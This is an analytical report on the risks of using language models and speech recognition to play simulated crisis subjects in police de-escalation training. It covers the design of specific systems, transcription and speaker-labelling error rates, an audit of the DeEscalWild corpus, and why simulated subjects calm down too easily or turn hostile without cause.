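# Safety risks of using language models to simulate or script de-escalation dialogue for police and crisis-response training

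## De-escalation training and how a simulated subject works

De-escalation means using talk, time and distance to calm a tense encounter and avoid or reduce the use of force. Police officers practise it largely through role-play, in which a colleague, trainer or paid actor pretends to be a person in crisis and the officer tries to calm them. Since about 2024, several companies and universities have been building systems to replace the human role-player with a simulated subject, a character whose lines come from a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The officer speaks aloud and a synthetic voice answers, often through a virtual-reality headset.

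An officer who practises on a simulated character that calms down at the first kind word, or becomes hostile for no reason, may learn something false about how people behave. This is a safety concern because the officer may then apply that lesson to real people, some of whom will be ill, frightened or holding a knife. The sources of such errors depend on how officers learn de-escalation and how the software works.

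### What officers learn, and who plays the subject

Federal law defines de-escalation, but police departments have never agreed on one definition. In the R Street Institute's *Examining the DOJ's National Standards for Law Enforcement De-Escalation Training* (2026), Jillian Snider traces the federal wording to a consensus policy that 11 law enforcement organisations endorsed. Under that definition, an officer acts or communicates to "stabilize the situation and reduce the immediacy of the threat", which gives the officer time to use alternatives to force, or less force. In practice, the officer keeps some distance, stays behind cover, keeps talking and waits for backup before making physical contact. De-escalation does not commit the officer to avoiding force, and it does not apply when the officer faces an immediate deadly threat.

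De-escalation training is now common in the United States, but it is not uniform. Eight states required it before 2009, and at least 18 do now, according to Snider. Of the 100 largest cities, 77 have written de-escalation into their use-of-force policies, though such a policy does not guarantee that officers practise it in training. More than 50 programmes compete for agencies' business, and they differ widely in length and method. The Department of Justice published national standards for the training only on 5 August 2026, under a 2022 law.

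Crisis Intervention Team (CIT) training, one of the two courses usually used as reference points, began in Memphis in 1988 after a fatal police shooting and the outcry that followed. It runs for 40 hours, and its teachers include police trainers, clinicians, people with a mental illness and their relatives. *Assessing law enforcement officer skills in Crisis Intervention Team (CIT) research* (Watson, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) puts role-play at about nine of those hours. Officers in a class normally take turns, so each probably spends far less than nine hours talking to a role-player.

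The other course, ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics), takes 12 hours and comes from the Police Executive Research Forum, a research and membership body for police leaders. It focuses on people who behave erratically and are either unarmed or carrying a weapon other than a gun, such as a knife or a bat. Officers learn a five-step loop: collect information, assess the threat, consider legal powers and policy, pick an option, then act and reassess. They apply it to filmed cases and acted scenarios. It is harder to say whether courses like these change what happens in real encounters, and Watson and colleagues call the evidence on CIT and use of force mixed.

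A good role-player adjusts to the officer, and the scripts Watson and colleagues wrote for a randomised trial of CIT show how much direction this takes. Each script gives the actor a backstory, an opening, behaviours and statements for the start, middle and end of the scene, and directions for raising or lowering agitation according to the officer's response. The scenes last up to five minutes and cover mania with a refusal to leave, psychosis with agitation, and depression with suicidal thoughts. Each has three versions, so that officers who return after three and six months do not meet the same story twice.

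The scripts also set limits. In the psychosis scene, the subject holds a blunt object such as a pipe or a wrench, but he starts more than 20 feet from the officer, never closes the distance and never raises the object in a threatening way. An officer may still choose to use force, but nothing the actor does will require it. The actor improvises within those limits, and when an officer tries something unplanned, a person who understands the exercise decides what the subject would do next. Software has to reproduce both the improvisation and the limits by other means.

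Live role-play takes a lot of people and time. The trial needed actors who could repeat the same five-minute performance up to 45 times in one testing day, or nearly four hours of acting. The team could not vary the subject's race and gender within a type of scene, partly because that would have required more actors, and it dropped scenes with relatives or bystanders because one actor had to carry each version. In ordinary training, other officers sometimes play the subject. In ArborXR's *Axon* (2025), a podcast interview, Thi Luu, who runs virtual-reality training at the police-equipment company Axon, describes agencies with too few staff and trainers, for which taking officers off the street is itself an expense. Luu sells the alternative, but the complaint is plausible because each practice conversation occupies a trainer, a role-player and an officer.

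### Three jobs for a language model

The risks of using a language model depend on its role. It can play the subject, with the officer responding to what it says. It can write material in advance, such as a scenario's backstory or sample lines for an officer to say to a suicidal man. A person can then review the text before any trainee sees it, but a mistake the reviewer misses reaches every class that uses the script. In live use, a model can suggest words during a real encounter or emergency call, where a bad line may reach a person in crisis within seconds.

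In practice the first two jobs overlap. Police in Fort Worth, Texas, are testing a trainer from the University of Texas at Arlington in which human experts write the scenarios and the model speaks within them. Axon (2025) advertises a design that removes the need for manual scripting. If it does, the model that plays the part also makes up much of the story during the session, so there is no script for anyone to read beforehand.

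### From text prediction to a character

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every possible next token it computes a probability given all the tokens so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is therefore a product:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

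Here $c$ is the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it starts to answer. The program usually picks partly at random among the more likely tokens, so an officer can say the same sentence on two different days and get different answers.

The prompt for a simulated subject typically contains a persona, instructions about the exercise and a transcript of the conversation so far. The persona describes the character's history, mood and manner. One of Luu's examples is a call about someone loitering in a parking garage, whom the officer has to persuade to leave. A persona for that scene might give the character a name, a lost job, a grudge against the police and a willingness to go once somebody has listened for a minute. The persona makes suitable replies likely and unsuitable ones unlikely, but nothing in the model enforces it.

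A simulated character that rarely breaks persona in any one reply can still do so in a large share of training sessions, because each session contains many replies. When Axon tested its own characters, it analysed 1,564 replies from 30 full sessions, or about 52 per session. Suppose, for illustration, that each reply independently has a 1 per cent chance of breaking persona. The chance of at least one break in a session is then $1 - 0.99^{52}$, or about 41 per cent.

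Much of how a model speaks is set before a police trainer uses it. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which lets it imitate almost any kind of speaker, including furious ones. Alignment training then makes it helpful, polite and likely to avoid causing harm. These qualities are good in an assistant, but they make it harder for the model to convincingly portray a man screaming at a police officer, so the designer has to counteract them through the prompt.

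If the prompt is too weak, a designer can also use fine-tuning or retrieval. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on examples from one field, such as transcripts of crisis calls. It costs more than editing a persona because it changes the model itself, and the designer first has to find suitable transcripts. Retrieval doesn't change the model. Before each answer, the software looks up relevant passages in an approved text and adds them to the prompt, though the model can still ignore or contradict them.

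That last case is an example of hallucination, in which a model produces fluent statements that have no basis. In training, hallucinated dialogue means words or facts that neither the scenario nor the recording supports. For example, the character in the garage might mention a daughter whom no scenario author created. A good officer will ask about her, and from then on the exercise depends on a fact that no instructor approved. Actors invent things too, but a trainer can correct an actor in one sentence and reasonably expect the correction to hold for the rest of the day.

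### One spoken turn through the Arlington trainer

The Arlington researchers built their prototype from Fort Worth's teaching material and transcripts of live conversations. The 2025 version is a useful example because its parts are standard and easy to tell apart. An officer might say to a frightened subject, "I can hear that you're scared, and I'm going to stay over here."

1. A microphone picks up the sentence, and Google's Cloud Speech-to-Text service turns it into written words. The later steps work from this transcript, so the officer's tone of voice drops out at the very start.
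2. The retrieval software converts the sentence into a list of numbers, computed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares this list with those for scenario passages that experts wrote, and adds the closest passages to the prompt.
3. A separate module keeps a running estimate of the subject's emotional state, with dimensions such as agitation, fear and calmness. It searches the officer's words for "success" phrases, which express things like empathy or validation, and for "failure" phrases, which confront or dismiss. The first kind moves the emotional score up and the second moves it down.
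4. The language model, a light and fast one from Google called Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, receives the prompt with the added passages and generates the subject's reply.
5. A text-to-speech program reads the reply aloud. The emotional score sets the pitch and speed of the voice, so that a distressed subject sounds different from a relieved one.

The language model generates the subject's words, but the subject's tone is set by a score based on a list of phrases, so the words and tone may not match. If an officer shows patience in words that aren't on the list, the subject's voice doesn't soften, even if the model's reply does. An officer can also say a listed phrase with a sneer and get full credit for it, because the transcript doesn't capture the sneer.

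*UTA develops AI tutor that teaches, not tells* (Agor, 2026), a later article from the university, describes a more ambitious system. It reports that the software recognises when an officer is kind and listening, picks up a topic the person wants to talk about, or fails to connect, and that it steers the conversation accordingly. A phrase list could not do all of that, so either the team has replaced the prototype's mechanism or the article overstates what the software can do. The article gives no technical detail that would show which is true.

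A simulated subject can also be slow to reply. In a pilot with three officers, who otherwise rated the conversation as logical and responsive, the delay between turns averaged 4.3 seconds. Converting speech to text and text to speech took the longest and varied the most, so a faster language model would help only a little. The researchers attribute the delay to cloud processing and propose running the components locally.

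In ordinary conversation people usually answer in well under a second. At 4.3 seconds a turn, ten exchanges contain 43 seconds of silence. Silence means something in a crisis, since officers learn to pause on purpose and a real subject may refuse to answer. With this much lag, an officer cannot easily tell whether the simulated subject is refusing to answer or the system is still producing a reply. Delay also limits the safeguards a designer can add. A second program that checked each reply before the voice spoke it would catch some bad lines, but it would also make every reply slower.

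### How much each design leaves to the model

The more freely a simulated subject can reply, the less certain a trainer can be of what the officer will encounter. Axon, MILO and the University of Kentucky have each balanced freedom and predictability differently.

Axon, which also makes the TASER and body-worn cameras, combines its language model with techniques from video games. A database stores facts about the conversation, such as the character's emotions, what the officer has said and the circumstances of the scene. A rules engine guides the character's reactions according to trust, tone and progress towards calm. For matching rules to facts, Axon cites a talk by Elan Ruskin of the game company Valve on choosing game dialogue by fuzzy pattern matching, in which the program looks for the rule that best fits the current facts. A language model then chooses what happens next, using the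 character's aim, the scene, the persona, the full transcript, the stored facts and what Axon calls "rule nudges". Other components handle speech, facial expression and gesture. In the company's example, a motel guest starts out calm about a noise complaint and turns defensive when the officer sounds impatient.

A designer can enforce a rule in two ways. The software can remove an action from the list of things the character can do, which makes the action impossible, or it can add a sentence to the prompt, which only changes the odds. A trainer would want the software to rule out some actions entirely, such as the man closing the distance in the CIT trial's psychosis scene. The word "nudges" in Axon's description suggests that at least some of its rules are only sentences in the prompt, but the description doesn't make clear which ones.

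Axon says its system responds in under 1.5 seconds, which it attributes to running several models at once. That may well be much faster than Arlington's 4.3 seconds, but the figures are hard to compare because Arlington's is an average from logs of real sessions, and Axon gives only an upper limit with no test conditions.

MILO Range, a maker of police simulators, gives the instructor more control. According to Police Magazine's *First Look* (2025), the instructor chooses a character, sets its level of compliance and other attributes, and enters key phrases for the character to say. A compliance setting is cruder than a rules engine, but an instructor can understand it without software training. The key phrases may be the more valuable control. In a lesson on asking directly whether someone is thinking of suicide, the instructor wants every trainee to hear the remark that should prompt the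 question, and the model might never produce that remark without a key phrase.

MILO's system also runs without an internet connection, which the company's executive director, Robert McCue, says is for customers' security. Running offline keeps recordings of officers' practice off outside servers. It probably also limits the size of the model, since the largest models need far more hardware than a training room has.

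The Kentucky project, led by the computer scientist Stephen Ware, exerts the most control over the simulation. The University of Kentucky (2025) describes a planning algorithm and mentions no language model. Such planners generally start with a list of possible actions, each with preconditions and effects, and search for sequences that produce a useful outcome. Ware's team often has to look five, ten or even 20 steps ahead. This is hard because even with only five options at each step, 20 steps allow $5^{20}$ sequences, or about 95 trillion. Ware says the aim is to find the few that will seem realistic and make a worthwhile exercise, whatever the human player does. He notes that people who have played few video games do all kinds of unexpected things.

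This kind of planner offers the firmest guarantee of the three because it cannot make the subject do anything its designers never defined. It guarantees that the subject's behavior is consistent, but not that it is correct. Ware wants officers who break with best practice to see the consequences, so somebody has to decide what those consequences are. If the designers get them wrong, the simulation will consistently teach the mistake. More control also requires more work from the designers, who have to define in advance whatever they want the subject to be able to do.

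| Design | What picks the subject's next move | What people can fix in advance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role-player in the CIT trial | The actor, within a script | Backstory, key behaviours, limits, directions for agitation | A natural pause |
| Arlington | Language model, with passages from retrieval | Scenario text, success and failure phrases | 4.3 seconds on average |
| Axon | Language model, with nudges from rules | Persona, aim of the character, rules | Under 1.5 seconds, by the company's account |
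| MILO | Language model, within the instructor's settings | Compliance, other attributes, key phrases | No figure given |
| Kentucky | Planning algorithm | Possible actions, good and bad outcomes | No figure given |

The right design for a department depends on whether the exercise is for practice or assessment. Lawrence Kehoe, a law enforcement specialist at MILO, considers variety a benefit because when five officers go through a scenario in a row, the first cannot tell the others what to expect. Variety seems right for practice but is a problem for assessment, and Watson and colleagues went to great lengths to give every officer in their trial the same subject. Washington State's police academy, the Criminal Justice Training Commission (WSCJTC), praises Axon's existing virtual-reality modules because every recruit gets the same ones, which it considers fairer. The academy also looks forward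 to AI-driven conversations, which would be less uniform. If a department passed or failed recruits on their conversations with a free-running character, it would in effect be giving each recruit a different test.

### What police use in late 2026

Axon's Verbal Skills Training app has reached general release, though Axon's announcements give different dates. In May 2025, police agencies were testing the app, and Axon planned to offer it in the United States and Canada late that year. In its September release notes, Axon (2025) said the app would be released later that month. In the October notes, Axon (2025) listed the app as new and "powered by generative AI", and scheduled the update for US police customers on 29 October. Axon marked several other features in those notes as early access, but not this one.

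Two other accounts suggest the product was not yet available. In an interview ArborXR published on 5 November, Luu still describes it as "launching soon", most likely because the interview was recorded some weeks earlier. In an undated notice about its pilot of Axon's headsets, WSCJTC describes AI-driven conversations as still to come. Axon's release notes deserve more weight than either because Axon uses them to tell paying customers what they can access.

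The app's availability date does not show how many agencies use it. Luu puts the number of US police agencies at 17,000, and the interviewers say Axon's virtual reality is in thousands of organisations. The interviewers' figure covers the whole range, including TASER drills and filmed scenarios that involve no language model. In its July 2026 notes, Axon (2026) announced casino scenarios and a team-tactics app for the headsets, but the list of contents has no entry for verbal skills. Such notes record changes, so the omission is not evidence that Axon has withdrawn the product.

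The Arlington trainer is still being tested. In *Fort Worth police learn de-escalation techniques with AI tool designed at UTA*, Corning (September 2026) reported that the tool lets Fort Worth officers practise tense interactions before they deal with real people. According to WBAP's *Fort Worth Police Turn To AI For Real-Time De-Escalation Training* (2026), the system also scores officers' words in real time. This score could be a grade for the officer, or only the running score that drives the simulated subject's mood. The Fort Worth police department sponsors the work, the US Department of Justice funds it and, as Agor notes, a serving officer designed the training content. The police department therefore has a stake in the tool it is testing, which is a reason to want an independent evaluation.

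MILO was selling its feature as an add-on by May 2025. The Kentucky simulation was still a research project in March 2025, when officers from the university's police department took part in a scenario they had helped design from a real incident. Axon offers a related product, MetaCoach, for staff outside the police. They talk to a virtual character to calm an angry visitor or stop a patient from leaving the unit, then receive feedback on their approach.

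Departments will also differ in how they supervise the practice, which may matter as much as which system they buy. Kehoe, in arguing for MILO, assumes an instructor is in the room and can watch the trainee more closely because they no longer have to invent the character's answers. Axon promotes training anytime, anywhere, and Luu hopes officers will put on a headset for ten minutes at the start of a shift. The police in Joliet, Illinois, one of Axon's heaviest users, currently have a facilitator to set officers up for their monthly sessions. An instructor who is listening can stop the exercise if the simulated subject invents a fact or becomes enraged for no reason. An officer training alone has no one to ask whether the subject's reaction was a fair response to what the officer said.

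## Misheard speech and words credited to the wrong speaker

A simulated subject's replies depend on a transcript of the officer's speech, so if speech recognition drops a word, the subject responds to a sentence the officer never spoke and can react unfairly. Transcription errors can also enter earlier, when developers turn recordings of real police encounters into training data. Software has to identify what people said and who said it, and a model that learns from a faulty transcript can repeat the errors in later sessions.

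### Wrong words in the practice room

The usual measure of transcription is the word error rate. Researchers compare the software's transcript with a reference, normally one a person has made, and count the differences:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the software replaced with other words, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words in the reference.

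The error rate counts all words equally. If an officer says "I'm not going to hurt you" and the software drops "not", that is one error in six words, or 17 per cent, the same as if it had dropped "going". But dropping "not" turns the sentence into a threat to the simulated subject. In the Arlington trainer, every later step would use the wrong sentence. The officer would see a frightened man recoil from reassurance, with no sign that the software had caused it.

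Most published error rates for police speech come from recordings made on the street, and many are high. Senthil and Fokoué (2026), in *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, tested a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, on body-camera videos. Its word error rate was 61.9 per cent, and it transcribed "They just wrecked at the roundabout" as "They just the the". Fine-tuning on 42 videos cut the rate to 37.3 per cent, though the test set had only six videos. Senthil and Fokoué also report rates of 37.8 per cent for simple traffic stops and 78.9 per cent for crash scenes. Those two figures probably describe the model before fine-tuning, since the tuned model's average is lower than both.

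Larger models make fewer errors. Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, measured an error rate of 32.4 per cent with the large version of Whisper. That figure is rough, because the reference transcript had only 484 words, about three minutes of talk, and the eight recordings included a parliamentary debate and a television interview as well as body-camera footage. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts* reports a much lower rate, 10.3 per cent, and about 60 per cent of those errors were wrong words rather than missing or added ones. The study also assessed whether each wrong word made sense in its sentence, because a person checking the transcript can easily miss one that does.

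Error rates should be much lower in a practice room than on the street, because the officer can wear a microphone close to the mouth and there is no wind or siren. But officers still raise their voices, talk over the subject and use terms such as "Signal 13" and "Mirandize", which Senthil and Fokoué say general recognisers turn into everyday words. A department can find out how much this matters by typing up what officers said in a few sessions and comparing it with the software's transcript.

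Removing noise before transcription may increase errors. Vishnoi and colleagues found that noise-removal software had this effect even though it made recordings clearer to people, probably because it also removed details the recogniser relied on. A better remedy may be to use the confidence score that some recognisers attach to each word. When confidence is low, the simulated subject could ask "What did you say?", as a frightened person naturally might.

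### Words invented during silence

Whisper can also produce fluent sentences when nobody is speaking, because it generates text one token at a time, much as a language model does. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis by Koenecke and colleagues, which found unsupported content in about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcriptions. Roughly 38 per cent of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. If the 1 per cent rate held for each of an officer's turns, the chance of at least one such error would grow over a session, as it does with rare breaks in persona.

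The problem is far more common when the audio contains no speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper various sounds without speech and found that some invented phrases recurred. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* reports that they got text from 40.3 per cent of these inputs. Much of that text was repeated acknowledgements, fillers and phrases typical of subtitles.

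These short phrases are awkward for de-escalation training because pausing is part of the skill. Suppose an officer asks a suicidal man a question and correctly waits. If the recogniser inserts "okay, thank you" into the silence, the simulated man responds to those words, and the officer learns that waiting gets an odd answer. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes higher rates of hallucination among speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

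These rates may not apply to the Arlington trainer, which uses Google's speech service. But a product that does not name Whisper may still have the problem. Developers have trained other recognisers, including Distil-Whisper, on transcripts produced by Whisper, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* warns that they can inherit the defect.

There are several partial remedies. Barański and colleagues listed phrases that the recogniser often invents and deleted them from finished transcripts. That works well for a phrase no officer would say, but less well for "okay", which an officer might really have said. Another remedy is to detect speech first and send only those stretches to the recogniser. The detector Vishnoi and colleagues used missed about 23 per cent of the speech in their noisy recordings, so it could also delete something an officer said quietly. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) changes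 the model itself, cutting invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80 per cent without making it worse at recognising speech. That is probably the most promising of the three, though an 80 per cent cut from a rate of 40 per cent would still leave invented text on about one clip in 12.

### How researchers built DeEscalWild

Recordings of real encounters are useful because general-purpose models tend to speak too politely for the role of someone in crisis. In 2026 a team at Arlington, including researchers who had worked on the trainer, published a corpus of transcripts for fine-tuning smaller models. Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026), in *DeEscalWild*, describe how they made it:

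1. They collected about 5,000 public videos from 23 sources on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, and transcribed them with Whisper.
2. A language model read each transcript and marked 30 signals as present or absent, such as police commands, accusations and calming language.
3. A fixed rule kept a video if it had no signs of irrelevant material, at least two signs of police involvement, and at least three signs of either escalation or de-escalation. This left 1,500 encounters.
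4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can take audio directly, transcribed those videos again. It also gave each voice a number and inferred whether the speaker was an officer, a civilian or someone else.
5. The team removed preview clips and narration, then replaced names, places and other identifying details with placeholders.

The transcripts contain 285,887 turns of dialogue and about 3.6 million words. Gemini's part of the work cost about $120, or eight cents a video, which explains why the team didn't transcribe everything by hand. The team first tried pyannote, a dedicated tool for telling speakers apart, but its labels were unreliable.

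The first filter used only the words spoken, which are a poor guide to tension. Hasan and colleagues warn that an officer calmly saying "I understand you are upset" to a cooperative person could look like escalation. Under their automated labels, 90.6 per cent of the encounters are high severity, but human annotators who watched 100 of the videos put 33 in the categories for low or no tension. The two scales differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the automated labels overstate how heated the encounters are.

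Some unwanted material also appears to have survived the cleaning. In one of the paper's example transcripts, a narrator introduces "this teen's suspicious looking car" in the middle of an interrogation. Later the teenager says "I'm miss you. I'm miss you", which is almost certainly a mishearing. A model trained on that transcript would learn the line as an example of a real suspect's speech.

### What the audit of 100 videos found

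Splitting a recording by speaker, to establish who spoke when, is called diarization. Its standard measure counts seconds instead of words:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{T_{\text{FA}} + T_{\text{MS}} + T_{\text{SE}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

In this diarization error rate, $T_{\text{FA}}$ is the time the software reported speech when nobody was speaking (a false alarm), $T_{\text{MS}}$ is the duration of speech it missed, and $T_{\text{SE}}$ is the duration of speech it credited to the wrong person. $T_{\text{total}}$ is the total time people spoke.

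Two annotators checked 100 of the 1,500 videos. Out of 313,737 words, one counted 2,881 errors and the other 2,410. These are word error rates of 0.91 and 0.77 per cent, or between 24 and 29 wrong words in an average video. The diarization error rates were higher, at 8.16 and 6.26 per cent. At those rates, in an 18-minute encounter filled with speech, the software would miss, invent or give to the wrong speaker between 68 and 88 seconds of speech.

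The audit doesn't break that total down, so the share caused by crediting speech to the wrong speaker is unknown. In the test by Vishnoi and colleagues, such misattribution made up 7.7 percentage points of a total diarization error of 44.7 per cent, or about a sixth. If the same proportion held in DeEscalWild, 12 to 15 seconds of an 18-minute encounter would be credited to the wrong speaker. Gemini works differently from their software, though, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

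The word error rate of under 1 per cent is surprisingly low, roughly a fortieth of what Vishnoi and colleagues measured. *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police* (2023), an earlier study of police traffic stops, reported rates of 43.55 to 49.07 per cent for community members, who usually stand farther from the body camera than the officer wearing it. A simulated subject has to imitate the speech of these community members.

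Gemini may be much better than the older software, but the way the team ran the audit probably also improved its results. The annotators checked Gemini's transcript against the video instead of writing their own first. Someone who has just read a plausible sentence is likely to hear it in noisy audio, so this method tends to miss plausible errors. The sample also came only from videos that had passed the filter, so it cannot show how many chaotic encounters the filter discarded because Whisper had garbled them.

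The total "speech time" in the paper's audit is 107,873 seconds, or about 18 minutes per video, which is also the average length of a video. If the annotators counted silence as speech, the reported diarization error rates are too low. If people were talking for only two-thirds of that time, the same errors would give rates of 9.4 and 12.3 per cent. The paper also gives a second pair of word error rates, 1.24 and 0.61 per cent, that doesn't match its table.

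The annotators' agreement figures on other questions, such as audio quality, are also odd. They include 90.9, 63.6 and 45.5 per cent. With 100 videos, every percentage would be a whole number, but these fit a sample of 11 videos or a multiple of 11. The corpus is still useful, but a developer should treat the published rates as optimistic until someone transcribes a sample independently.

Hasan and colleagues trace the errors to four causes:

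- **Poor sound.** Wind, sirens, radio traffic and the movement of the camera hide words, and the software often misses quiet or distant speech altogether.
- **People talking at once.** The software may drop one of the voices. It also misses or misassigns short responses such as "okay" and "mhm". *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), from a separate project on body-camera footage, likewise names overlapping speech as an unsolved problem.
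- **Confusion between speakers.** Two officers who sound alike can become one speaker, and a person who arrives late can inherit somebody else's label.
- **Length.** In recordings of more than 40 minutes, labels become inconsistent, and the software sometimes fails to process speech near the end.

The second cause matters most for de-escalation. People interrupt and shout over each other when an encounter is getting worse, so errors probably cluster around the escalation triggers that a simulated subject most needs to react to correctly. Errors in small words matter too, because a subject's first "okay" may be the earliest sign that they are starting to listen to the officer.

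The audit also gives no separate error rates for people who are shouting or crying, or for different dialects. The team estimates that 12.9 per cent of the corpus is in African American Vernacular English. If Gemini transcribed that speech less accurately, the average error rate would not show it.

### When an officer's line becomes the subject's

One of the paper's examples shows how one wrong speaker label can lead to more. An officer has stopped a driver and asks whether he has just made a transaction. The driver repeats the question, and the officer rephrases it as "Did you just buy the vehicle?" The transcript merges the driver's repetition and the officer's rephrasing into one turn and attributes it to the driver. The labels are then reversed for the next few turns, so the driver's answer, "Six months ago", is attributed to the officer, and the officer's request for proof of insurance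 is attributed to the driver.

Fine-tuning turns this into a lesson. At each turn $t$, the model receives the conversation so far, $h_t$, and the officer's latest line, $o_t$, and has to predict the civilian's reply, $r_t$. In its usual form, training adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log P(r_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

which means making the recorded replies more likely. The formula takes the labels as given. Here $o_t$ is "Six months ago" and $r_t$ is a request for proof of insurance, so the model becomes slightly more likely to have a driver ask a police officer for documents. If the mislabelled line were "put your hands behind your back", the model would learn that people in custody give that order.

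A few such errors among hundreds of thousands of turns will most likely cause a simulated subject to speak only an occasional line that belongs to the officer, because correct examples greatly outnumber them. The errors could also make the subject's speech a little calmer and more orderly than it should be, since officers tend to be more formal and procedural than the people they stop. Hasan and colleagues did not compare their models with one trained on corrected transcripts, so the size of either effect is unknown.

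The team's tests may not reveal whether a model has learned these errors, because the 150 test encounters received the same automated transcription and speaker labels, with no human correction. Where a label is wrong, a sensible civilian reply will match the reference answer poorly, and a model that has learned the error may score better.

Some of these mistakes would be easy to find because the corpus is text. A developer could search the civilian lines for phrases that almost only police use, such as "step out of the vehicle", and have a person check the hits against the recording. The reviewer should also check the turns just before each hit, since one merged turn can cause the lines after it to be labeled wrongly. This search would miss an "okay" credited to the wrong speaker, because either speaker might say it.

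### Errors in AI-written police reports

Police already use software that turns body-camera recordings into draft reports, and its mistakes offer some evidence of what can go wrong with the same kind of audio. In the best-known example, a draft described an officer in Heber City, Utah, turning into a frog, according to FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* (December 2025). A police sergeant explained that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated the story and credited FOX 13.

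*Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), in the local newspaper Park Record, gives a different version. It reports that the Heber City police chief told the story to the city council in late October and said it came from his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan. In this version the film was *Harry Potter*, and a magic book also began granting wishes. Heber City's trial didn't start until November, so West Jordan is the more likely origin. In both accounts, film dialogue entered a draft report, which makes the core of the story credible, but neither outlet published the draft.

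The speech recognition may have worked correctly in this case, since the film's characters presumably did say something about a frog. The mistake was to treat their words as part of the police encounter, a form of misattribution, and the language model then wrote them up as an event. An absurd error like this is easy to spot, but if the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have included a plausible threat or confession.

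It is hard to say how common such errors are. Park Record reports that Draft One, Axon's report-writing product, does not keep its original draft, so nobody can later compare that draft with the report the officer signed. David Ferguson, who heads an association of Utah defence lawyers, worries about transcription errors with accents and slang. Axon says its own studies found no statistically significant difference between races in the completeness, consistency or word choice of the output. The company promised a more detailed report in April 2024, but the newspaper could not find one.

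WOND Radio's *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* describes how an Arizona judge released a man accused of drunk driving in November 2026, after an officer's report disclosed help from a product called Truleo. The judge said he could not tell whether AI had written the factual allegations. Nobody had shown that the software had transcribed speech incorrectly, so the case is weaker evidence of such errors than it may seem.

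DeEscalWild, a source of training data, comes from the same kind of recording as the Utah report, so speech from a television or bystander could end up in a simulated subject's lines, just as background speech ended up in that report. In live practice with one officer at one microphone, the software does not have to work out who is speaking, because it generated the subject's words itself. It could still confuse speakers if a second officer joins in, if the subject's synthetic voice leaks from a loudspeaker into the microphone, or if an instructor offers advice and the simulated subject answers it.

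An officer is supposed to read a draft report before signing it, but in a practice session the transcript goes straight to the model, which replies as the subject before anyone can correct errors. A training system could show the transcript alongside the audio when the session ends. If an officer's reassurance made the subject panic, the officer could then check whether the software had dropped the word "not".

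## Why simulated subjects calm down too easily or turn hostile without cause

Even when the software transcribes an officer's words correctly, the simulated subject may calm down although the officer has done nothing to calm it, or turn hostile toward an officer who has been polite. If the subject calms down too easily, telling the model to be more aggressive can replace the first fault with the second, because it makes the subject angrier with everyone without making it more responsive to what a particular officer says.

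### What sets the subject's mood

The Arlington trainer changes the subject's mood in response to listed phrases, Axon's uses rules to shift it slightly, and MILO's lets an instructor set it in advance with a compliance control. In all three, the language model also has tendencies that come largely from alignment training. These determine how the subject reacts when an officer says something that matches no phrase and triggers no rule.

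A simple equation helps to separate the officer's influence from everything else. Let $m_t$ be how calm the subject is after turn $t$, and let $q_t$ be how well the officer handles the next turn, with negative values for rudeness or threats:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + a\,q_t + b + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $a$ is the subject's sensitivity to the officer, $b$ is a drift that happens whatever the officer does, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. A subject that calms down too easily has a positive $b$. Unprompted hostility comes from a negative $b$, or from random variation large enough to make the subject angry without provocation. Real moods are more complicated, but the officer is practising how to influence the subject, so $a$ has to be large compared with the other two. Adding "be aggressive" to a prompt most likely lowers $b$ and leaves $a$ unchanged.

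### Three officers and 26 replies

The Arlington pilot gives a rough idea of the drift in one police training simulator. Three male officers, aged 35 to 53 with five to 29 years of service, each had one conversation with the simulated subject and rated it on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged 6.67 for logical responses, 6.33 for a consistent story and 6.00 for realistic emotional expression. The lowest average was 5.33, for how the subject responded to de-escalation tactics, the quality that matters most in this kind of practice.

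The researchers also scored the subject's replies with VADER, a program that rates the wording of a text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Only two replies followed an officer's remark that contained a listed "success" phrase, and both were positive, with an average score of 0.56. The other 24 replies followed remarks without one, and 75 per cent of those replies were positive. The average score for all 24 was 0.30.

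The researchers treat the two positive replies as support for their hypothesis that the phrases shift the subject's mood, though they say they need more data. This support is very weak, because if the phrases did nothing and every reply had a 75 per cent chance of being positive, both replies would still be positive 56 per cent of the time ($0.75^2$).

The 24 other replies are more informative because the phrase list did not affect them. The subject was still pleasant in three out of four, as we would expect from a subject with a positive drift. The officers' workload ratings are also consistent with this. On scales from 0 to 20, they rated mental demand at 4.33 and frustration at 2.33, which seems low for practice at calming a person in crisis.

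These results don't necessarily show a flaw in the simulation. The officers had served for 19 years on average, and two of them called themselves very confident at de-escalation. They may have been patient and kind in words that weren't on the list, so a real person might have softened too. VADER also measures wording rather than calmness, so a suicidal man who says "I love my kids, they'd be better off without me" would probably get a positive score because of "love" and "better".

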